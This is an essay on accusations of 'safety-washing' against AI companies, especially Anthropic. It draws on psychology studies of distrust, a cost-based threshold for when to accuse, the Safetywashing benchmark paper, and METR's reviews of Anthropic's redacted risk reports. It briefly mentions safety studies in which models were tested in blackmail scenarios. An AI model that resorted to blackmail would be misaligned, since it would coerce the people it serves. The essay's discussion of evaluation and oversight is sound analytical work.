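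In Hafenbrädl's next two experiments, a resort owner who cared only about money cleaned up a polluted beach because his guests demanded it. In the better controlled one, with 601 participants, he scored 6.53 for morality if he advertised the clean-up, 6.98 if he kept it quiet, and 7.15 if he had renovated his kitchen instead. In the earlier one, the clean-up scored higher than a selfish project even when he advertised it, so people don't always rate a self-interested good deed below doing no good at all. But in both experiments he scored higher when he kept the clean-up quiet, which gives companies another reason to greenhush.

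Participants in these experiments knew from the story that the man was selfish, so the experiments show what may happen once people believe a false accusation, not that people make them. If a critic persuades the public that a company tests its models only for show, people may give the company less credit than they give a competitor that tests nothing, and may stop caring whether the tests work.

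Anthropic's position resembles the resort owner's, since it advertises its safety work and benefits from it. The research suggests that it would do better to say openly that a reputation for safety helps it sell Claude, which its talk of a "race to the top" partly does. The research also suggests that critics could usefully ask what the company would otherwise have done. The limited release of Mythos looks self-serving if the alternative was giving it free to the world's software maintainers, but responsible if the alternative was an ordinary product launch.

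This research is not grounds for dismissing Anthropic's critics, though. Holly Elmore, for example, has explained why she attacks Anthropic ahead of companies that others consider worse. Replying that people are biased against tainted altruism would be Bulverism, because it would assume she is wrong instead of addressing her reason.

### Resentment of people who seem to judge

Safety researchers also annoy people for reasons unrelated to profit. Anyone who refuses a job on moral grounds implies that the people who took it did something wrong. *Do-Gooder Derogation* (Minson and Monin, 2011) studied this resentment by asking meat-eaters about vegetarians.

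In the first study, 47 American students who ate meat wrote down three words that came to mind when they thought of vegetarians. Nearly half wrote at least one negative word, such as "self-righteous" or "annoying". The students rated vegetarians about a third of a point more moral than other people on a seven-point scale, but they expected vegetarians to see a gap almost ten times as large. Students who expected more disdain tended to choose harsher words, with a correlation of −0.52.

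The correlation can't show that the expected disdain caused the harsh words, because students who already disliked vegetarians might also have assumed the worst about their opinions. To address this, Minson and Monin varied the order of the questions in a second study of 255 students. Some thought about how vegetarians would judge them before rating vegetarians, and the others gave their ratings first. Those who thought about being judged first gave only slightly worse ratings, at 3.79 against 3.62 on a seven-point scale where higher numbers were worse.

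The evidence for this effect is weaker than the evidence for tainted altruism. The participants were all students, the second effect was small, and nobody appears to have repeated either study directly. Minson and Monin also built on an earlier experiment, in which people who had gone along with accusing a Black suspect disliked someone who refused to. FORRT's *The rejection of moral rebels*, an entry in a catalogue of replications, records two failed attempts to repeat that work.

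If the effect is real, it could explain some of the hostility towards Jacob Coxon. He said AI companies were gambling with people's lives, and any engineer who stayed in the industry could take that personally. But many of the accounts that attacked safety advocates after his resignation had political or financial reasons to do so, and nobody has tried to separate those reasons from wounded pride.

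### Whether accusations drive people away

Suppose two researchers do equally good safety work at an AI company, but one cares deeply whether outsiders think she is honest, while the other cares mainly about his salary. If critics call them both publicists, she has more reason to leave. If the accusation is repeated often enough, it could drive people like her out of safety work in the industry, making the accusation more accurate than it was at first. It could also discourage students like her from entering the field.

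Laboratory research supports one step of this argument. *The Detrimental Effects of No Trust* reports two studies of economic games in which players felt worse after others chose not to trust them, and their later dealings could suffer. However, the games involved nothing as consequential as a decision to change careers.

Fortune's account of Anthropic's break with its old allies is more relevant, but it mostly describes something other than the cost of false accusations. Nolan reports that most of Anthropic's early employees came from the AI safety community, which was among the company's closest allies for most of its five years. By November 2026, several prominent members of that community had turned against the company. Steven Adler told Nolan that Anthropic is "absolutely not the voice of the AI safety community". On the day Anthropic's shares began trading, more than 100 people, including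 Coxon, gathered outside its San Francisco headquarters to demand a ban on recursive self-improvement.

These people broke with Anthropic because they thought it was doing something dangerous. If they are right, Anthropic's conduct caused the break, not false accusations. Accusations also don't seem to have hurt its recruitment much, since it now has more than 5,000 employees. But that figure doesn't show who turned the company down, and former employees told Nolan that it had at times struggled to preserve its safety-conscious culture as it grew.

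Coxon is the clearest example of critics doubting a person's sincerity despite good evidence for it. Jones cited Coxon's warning as an example of self-promotion, although Coxon had given up his shares to make it. Coxon has since had doubts about resigning, but nothing connects them to how people treated him. Nobody has surveyed safety researchers about whether such accusations affected their careers, so the claim that honest people are leaving because of them is a guess.

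### How distrust avoids correction

Cynics may find it hard to discover that they are wrong. Psychologists have studied this with a game in which one player receives $10 and can keep it or send it to a stranger. If she sends it, the experimenter turns it into $40. The stranger can then split the money evenly or keep it all. The first player earns more on average by sending the money if more than half of strangers would split it.

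Roughly three-quarters of people entrusted with money in a trust game honour that trust, according to Fetchenhauer, Dunning and colleagues in *Trust as a personal resource*, but people typically underestimate the proportion by 20 to 30 per cent. Senior managers at an international bank played the game in 51 training seminars, and each group underestimated the proportion by at least 15 per cent.

In *Why So Cynical?* (2010), Detlef Fetchenhauer and David Dunning tested whether people stay too cynical because they soon find out when they have trusted a cheat, but usually never learn when they have distrusted someone honest. Participants watched 56 short videos of other players and decided whether to trust each one. Some then learned what every player had done, some learned only what the players they trusted had done, and some learned nothing. *The Trust Gap* reports that participants expected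 52 per cent of the players to be trustworthy, when 80 per cent were. Participants who heard about every player corrected this error. The others stayed about as cynical as before, including those who heard only about the players they had trusted.

In the same way, someone who ignores a safety report because a company wrote it won't discover that it was accurate. The comparison is closest for claims about motive, because no news comes out that shows whether an executive meant what he said. By contrast, sceptics who doubted that Mythos could find real flaws had a chance to correct themselves when Mozilla patched 271 of them, because that news reached everyone regardless of whom they had trusted.

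The game is a poor guide to how many companies deserve trust. Its players are anonymous strangers with a few dollars at stake, and most of the research comes from one group of collaborators. Corporate claims have a worse record. Lyon and Maxwell cite a study of American electricity companies between 1995 and 2003. Those that joined a voluntary programme for reporting greenhouse gases reported reductions while their emissions rose, and those that stayed out cut their emissions. In 2009 an environmental marketing firm judged that 98 per cent of 2,219 products with green claims involved at least one kind of greenwashing, though it counted vagueness as one kind.

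### The reputation of cynics

Cynicism may also persist because it looks clever. In *The cynical genius illusion*, Stavrova and Ehlebracht (2019) described two people to 195 Americans, one who believed that most people would lie or cheat for gain and one who believed that most wouldn't. Participants then chose which of the two should do various tasks. On average, they gave the cynic 70 per cent of the intellectual tasks, such as solving a mathematical problem, but only 6 per cent of the social ones, such as cheering up a lovesick teenager. The cynic's share of intellectual tasks fell to 56 per cent when the researchers left out the social tasks and called the second person's views "positive" instead of "idealistic", so part of the effect came from the wording.

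Cynics don't deserve their reputation for intelligence. In data on about 200,000 people from 30 countries, Stavrova and Ehlebracht found that cynical people generally did worse on tests of ability. Behavioral Scientist's *Instead of Being Cynical, Try Becoming Skeptical* adds that cynics are worse at spotting liars. These are averages for people who think badly of human nature in general, so they don't show that a particular person who distrusts OpenAI is less able. A commentator who attributes every announcement to greed does much less work than one who reads the system card, but may still win more admiration.

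Stavrova and Ehlebracht also found that able people tended to be cynical in countries where cynicism was justified, such as those with corrupt institutions, while less able people were cynical everywhere. They suggest that constant cynicism may be a sensible precaution for people who can't tell when they are being cheated. Many people can't evaluate an AI safety test themselves, so blanket distrust may protect them from the worst deceptions. Such distrust is harder to excuse in journalists and experts who can check.

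### When accusations do good

Accusations can also make companies behave better. In Lyon and Maxwell's model, the threat of exposure ends greenwashing at both companies and makes the one with the poor reputation publish everything. In AI, Daniel Kokotajlo kept his shares after journalists exposed OpenAI's agreements with departing employees. Criticism may also influence people who resent it. In Minson and Monin's second study, the students who had thought about being judged were harsher on vegetarians but also slightly less supportive of eating meat, although the difference in support was too small to rule out chance.

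Lars Thøger Christensen, Mette Morsing and Ole Thyssen argued in 2013 that a gap between what a company says about its responsibilities and what it does isn't always bad. They call statements of ideals that a company hasn't yet reached "aspirational talk", and think it can lead to improvement. Once a company has announced an ideal, its employees and critics can hold it to that ideal. On this view, an accusation of safety-washing may be what pushes the company to act on what it said.

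This argument gives critics a reason to complain about broken promises, but also a reason not to treat every unmet ideal as a fraud. A company that gets the same abuse for falling short of a high ideal as for never having one may stop announcing ideals. Announcing an ideal doesn't always change what a company does, though. Anthropic, for example, brought its promise to pause into line with its conduct by changing the promise.

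Sincere researchers should be able to bear some suspicion, and good research can benefit from it. Newman and Cain's findings are more credible because Alcala and colleagues doubted them enough to repeat the experiments, publish the data and check whether excluding confused participants had produced the result. Answering such doubts takes time, but the answers are useful. Safety researchers can answer similar questions about how many blackmail scenarios they tried or what they told the model. They can't do much about the accusation that they published the study for attention, because any reply they publish will get attention too.

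## How much evidence an accusation should need

Critics can rarely be certain that a company is safety-washing, so they have to decide how sure they need to be before accusing it. That depends on whether a false accusation would do more harm than failing to call out a real case.

Suppose that a false accusation costs F, a missed case costs M, and a correct decision costs nothing. If p is the probability of safety-washing, an accusation has an expected cost of (1 − p) × F, because it does harm only if the company is innocent. Silence has an expected cost of p × M. Accusing is the cheaper choice when (1 − p) × F is less than p × M, which rearranges to

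p > F / (F + M).

If a false accusation does 2 units of harm (F) and missing a real case of safety-washing does 6 (M), a critic should speak up whenever the probability that the company is safety-washing is above 25 per cent. The critic will then sometimes accuse companies that are probably innocent, much as a doctor orders biopsies of lumps that are probably harmless.

Unlike a biopsy, an accusation is public, so a false one can teach other companies that sacrifices earn them no trust. That weakens the honest signals they might have sent later. Counting this harm might raise F by 7, to 9, and the threshold to 60 per cent. But missed cases also weaken honest signals, because they let companies earn a good reputation with press releases. If that raises M by 7 too, the threshold falls to 41 per cent. Nobody has measured these harms, so critics can't use the formula to set the threshold, but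 they can use it to work out what they are assuming about those harms when they choose one.

Even a critic with a low threshold should look for evidence before accusing a company, unless looking would take a great deal of time or money. If he thinks that 30 per cent of safety announcements are safety-washing, and his threshold is 25 per cent, accusing every company would do less harm than accusing none. But 70 per cent of his accusations would be false. At 2 units of harm for each false accusation, that averages 1.4 per announcement, and he could avoid all of it if he found out which companies were guilty.

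### Why people who agree about the evidence still disagree

Someone who thinks AI might kill everyone will consider a missed case very harmful, because a company with sham safety tests might release the system that kills them. Someone who thinks chatbots are ordinary software will see the same sham as just misleading advertising. Suppose both set F, the harm of a false accusation, at 9, but the first sets M, the harm of a missed case, at 36 and the second sets it at 1. The first should accuse a company when the probability of a sham is above 20 per cent, and the second only when it is above 90. If both read the same documents and put the probability at 50 per cent, the first will publish an accusation and the second will think it irresponsible.

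Most accelerationists don't fear extinction, but their M can also be large because they think a successful capture scheme could leave a few companies in control of AI.

Fear of extinction can raise F too, so it doesn't always lower the threshold. If safety research inside AI companies might prevent a catastrophe, discrediting that research could help cause one. Multiplying both costs by ten leaves the threshold unchanged. This may be part of why Holly Elmore and Scott Alexander, who would both like a global pause, treat Anthropic so differently. Elmore sees little to lose in damaging its reputation, whereas Alexander's fallback plan relies on the most careful companies staying ahead.

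### The case for more accusations

Lizka Vaintrob warned on the Effective Altruism Forum in 2023 that unchallenged safety-washing confuses people about what safety requires, leads well-meaning people to work for or fund harmful companies, and creates a false sense of security.

The people best placed to notice safety-washing often have the most to lose by mentioning it. The formula left out any loss from making a correct accusation, but someone whose employer, funder or source of data is the accused does face one. If the accuser loses C whether or not the accusation is true, the threshold becomes (F + C) / (F + M). With F at 2 and M at 6, a personal loss of 3 raises it from 25 to about 63 per cent. A loss of 6 raises it to 100 per cent, so the accuser has no reason to speak even when certain.

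Dan Hendrycks, whose organisation was behind the MisAnthropic Statement, has reportedly claimed that some safety groups supported it privately but feared that public support would harm their relationships and funding. A petition's organiser has an interest in believing that it has silent supporters, and outsiders can't count them. But the fear is reasonable in a field where two of the best-known donors have invested in Anthropic. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the evaluator METR noted a similar pressure on itself, since its willingness to criticise Anthropic's redactions could affect its future access to AI companies.

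A LessWrong commenter reported talking to people who had worked closely with Anthropic and would probably describe some of its work as safety-washing. According to the commenter, these people kept quiet partly because Anthropic had asked people to sign non-disclosure agreements, which it has said it doesn't plan to enforce. This account is anonymous hearsay, but the commenter's comparison with FTX, the cryptocurrency exchange that collapsed in 2022, is more persuasive. Many former employees and associates reportedly knew FTX was reckless, but few said so publicly, and anyone reassured by their silence was badly misled.

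The thousands of posts Tyler Johnston collected suggest that outsiders make plenty of accusations. Too few come from people who have seen the evidence. Advice to be more careful before accusing anyone will therefore do harm if only insiders follow it.

### Criticism that leaves motive out

Critics have an option between accusing a company of safety-washing and staying silent. Vaintrob advises them to criticise organisations for things that are bad in themselves, and to explain why the safety work on display doesn't address the danger. This harms an innocent company less than an accusation would, and still does some good if the company is guilty.

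Suppose that such criticism does harm of only 0.5 if the company is sincere, and reduces the harm from 6 to 2 if the company is safety-washing. With F at 9, a critic should stay silent if the probability of safety-washing is below 11 per cent, criticise the work if it is between 11 and 81 per cent, and allege safety-washing only if it is higher. If he could only accuse or stay silent, he would stay silent up to 60 per cent. Being able to criticise the work lets him speak on much weaker evidence and gives him less reason to guess at motives.

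METR (2026) took this approach in May, when it reviewed part of Anthropic's February risk report. Anthropic had argued that there was very little risk of Claude Opus 4.6, or any of the company's weaker models, causing a catastrophe by automating research. METR judged the report's evidence inadequate, and agreed with the conclusion only because of other evidence, including its own tests of the model. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey with a small sample and coarse questions, and had counted one missing answer as a no. METR didn't speculate about Anthropic's reasons. It recommended better surveys, and by the time it published its review, it expected Anthropic to revise the report.

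### Testing a safety benchmark

An accuser can sometimes use statistics to show that a safety claim is empty, without arguing about motive. In the 2024 paper *Safetywashing*, Richard Ren, Hendrycks and colleagues asked whether benchmarks (standard tests) that supposedly measure a model's safety really measure its general ability. If they do, a company can raise its "safety" score by training a bigger model, then announce progress on safety without having done any safety work.

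They began with the scores of 26 chat models on a dozen tests of general ability, in subjects such as mathematics and medicine. After putting the scores on a common scale, they used principal component analysis to find the weighted combination of tests on which the models differed most. That combination captured about 71 per cent of the variation between models, so they used it as a single capability score. They then used Spearman's correlation to measure how closely the models' ranking by capability matched their ranking on each safety benchmark. The correlation is 100 per cent if the rankings are identical, around zero if unrelated, and −100 per cent if reversed.

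For example, suppose that five models, from most to least capable, are A, B, C, D and E, and that a safety benchmark ranks them B, A, C, E, D. Four models are one place out, so the squared differences in rank add up to 4. With five models, the correlation is

1 − (6 × 4) / (5 × (5² − 1)) = 0.8, or 80 per cent.

Ren and colleagues got nearly the same result for MT-Bench, a set of 80 conversational questions that researchers have used to measure alignment with human preferences. Its correlation with capability was 78.7 per cent, and they counted correlations below 40 per cent as low. For comparison, students' mathematics scores on the SAT and the ACT, two American college entrance exams that test much the same skills, have a correlation of 81.5 per cent. A company that cites a higher MT-Bench score as progress on safety has therefore mostly shown that its model is more capable.

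A safety benchmark can be useful even if its scores correlate highly with general capability, since a more capable model may really make fewer dangerous mistakes. Random scores would have a low correlation, so a low correlation isn't enough to show that a benchmark is good. A company may also have done real safety work but measured it badly. When a company announces a better safety score, readers should ask whether the model does better than other models of similar ability. They can often answer that from published results, without access to the company's internal communications.

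### What METR could see inside Anthropic

Outsiders can't check some claims unless the company gives them access. In its August 2026 risk report, Anthropic wrote that AI had sped up its research considerably, "but not yet by a factor of 2". The figure mattered because Anthropic's policy treats a doubling of the pace of progress as a warning threshold. The company added that it was "less confident in this assessment" than before, as SiliconANGLE reported. Zvi Mowshowitz, who often criticises Anthropic, was pleasantly surprised by how much it disclosed. He wrote in *Anthropic Risk Report* that some of the information was alarming and that the company hadn't been obliged to publish it, though he was assuming that it wasn't "silently omitting the worst of it".

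METR read a private version of the same report, and *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes how the two versions differed. In the private one, Anthropic's central estimate was just under 2. Anthropic thought this was more likely too high than too low, but wrote that a true figure above 2 also seemed "plausible". Using the private figures, METR calculated that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied an acceleration of 1.97.

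METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, published on November 5, 2026, agreed with Anthropic that the models of mid-July posed little risk of catastrophe, but thought it plausible that the company had already crossed its warning threshold by then. The acceleration figure was less than 2, which is consistent with Anthropic's public statement, but METR suggested that describing the acceleration as roughly 2 would have been more informative.

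METR could reach this conclusion because it had unusual access. Between August 12 and October 29, it had the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff working at Anthropic. They held about 15 interviews and studied internal data on benchmarks, computing power, headcount and the use of AI, as well as scores for unreleased models. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, explains that the unreleased models made it hard to believe that progress had jumped once, with Mythos, and otherwise continued at its old pace, which someone who looked only at public models could still argue.

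METR had much less information when it reviewed another section of the August report. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) was based only on the internal report, and Anthropic could have vetoed its publication. A reviewer who sees only the report can find faults in a company's reasoning but can't check the data behind it.

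Better access didn't give the public much more to check. METR's evaluators wrote in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic had redacted "a majority of the evidence we found most informative". The redactions included estimates of algorithmic progress, forecasts, and details of what might slow the research down. Ajeya Cotra points out in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026) that METR's reasons for attributing most of the current acceleration to AI are missing too. She works at METR but didn't work on the assessment or see the redacted evidence.

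METR's estimate that Anthropic's rate of progress has roughly doubled since October 2025 is uncertain. The evaluators said they wouldn't have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or three times the earlier rate, and the benchmark analysis gave only 1.4 times when it included other developers' models.

Anthropic said the redactions removed confidential information that could help other developers go faster. A sincere company and an insincere one would both protect such secrets, so the redactions are weak evidence either way. Anthropic's decision to drop another part of the assessment is more troubling. METR had planned to check how the company divided its computing power between safety and making models more capable, but Bot Mutiny reports that Anthropic withdrew this check midway, before METR reached any conclusion. Anthropic may have had a good reason, but those figures would have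 been among the best evidence of whether its spending matches what it says.

The August report doesn't fit the usual accusation that Anthropic exaggerates the power of its AI to impress investors, because a company doing that would have had reason to publish the higher figure. A critic could suggest that Anthropic wanted to avoid admitting it had reached its own threshold, but would then have to explain why it showed METR the private version. The strongest criticism doesn't depend on motive. Anthropic told the public that its research wasn't yet twice as fast, but left out how close its private estimate was to a doubling.

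### Whether "safety-washing" implies blame

People can also distort safety work without meaning to, and LessWrong users have argued about whether to call that safety-washing. They were discussing six papers from Anthropic's programme for research fellows. One commenter defended the programme, saying that at least four of the papers were really aimed at safety. The commenter added that safety-washing requires intent, so "accidental safetywashing" makes no more sense than "accidental first-degree murder".

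Another replied that greenwashing, like most of the evil in the world, seldom involves conscious scheming, because people rationalise what they do. They added that everyone would be suspicious of "cigarette safety" researchers at a tobacco company, even if the researchers believed they were being honest. On this view, research is safety-washing if the employer's interests explain its errors better than a neutral concern about risk does.

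A third commenter, who knew some of the researchers, thought the word was a personal attack on them and asked why critics didn't just say "bad safety research". Many of the supervisors had worried about AI for years before joining Anthropic, so the commenter thought the simpler explanation was that they were mistaken, if they were wrong at all. Critics could still allege bad motives, but they would need more evidence for that additional claim. The second commenter objected that calling something a personal attack discourages people from considering whether billions of dollars have influenced the research.

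They were partly arguing about different hypotheses. The one about unconscious bias can be tested without knowing anyone's intentions, because biased errors should mostly favour the company. If ten innocent errors were independent and equally likely to fall either way, nine or more would favour the company only about 1 per cent of the time. The critic has to count all the errors, including those that made the company look worse. In METR's reviews, the missing survey answer and the wording of the August statement both seem to make Anthropic's AI look less worrying. But even if both count as errors, two errors would both favour the company a quarter of the time by chance.

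Other commenters disagreed about blame. One argued that researchers whose work makes a dangerous business look acceptable are responsible for it, even if they have convinced themselves that their work is fine. Another doubted that blame changes anyone's behaviour, arguing that someone who bumps into a stranger on a train and crushes their lunch will respond better to "you smashed their food" than to being told that someone has come to hold them accountable.

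One way to combine these views is to borrow the legal idea of negligence, under which people can be blamed for harm they didn't intend. A researcher may be unable to see her own bias, but her employer can let outsiders look for it, and deserves blame if it refuses. Most readers will take "safety-washing" to mean dishonesty, however carefully critics define it. Critics who mean only that incentives have distorted the work should say that instead.

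### Before making the accusation

Before accusing a company of safety-washing, a critic should be able to fill in a table like this one, which uses the August risk report as its example.

| What the critic should state | Anthropic's August risk report |
|---|---|
| The company's claim, in its own words | AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2" |
| The conduct or evidence that counts against it | Anthropic's private version called a factor above 2 plausible, and METR calculated 1.97 from one indicator |
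| How rivals compare | OpenAI let METR and another group test how it monitors its AI agents for three weeks, but METR called Anthropic's access to research data unprecedented |
| What would clear the company | An independent reader of the redacted evidence confirms that it contains only secrets useful to competitors, and Anthropic lets METR finish checking how it divides its computing power |
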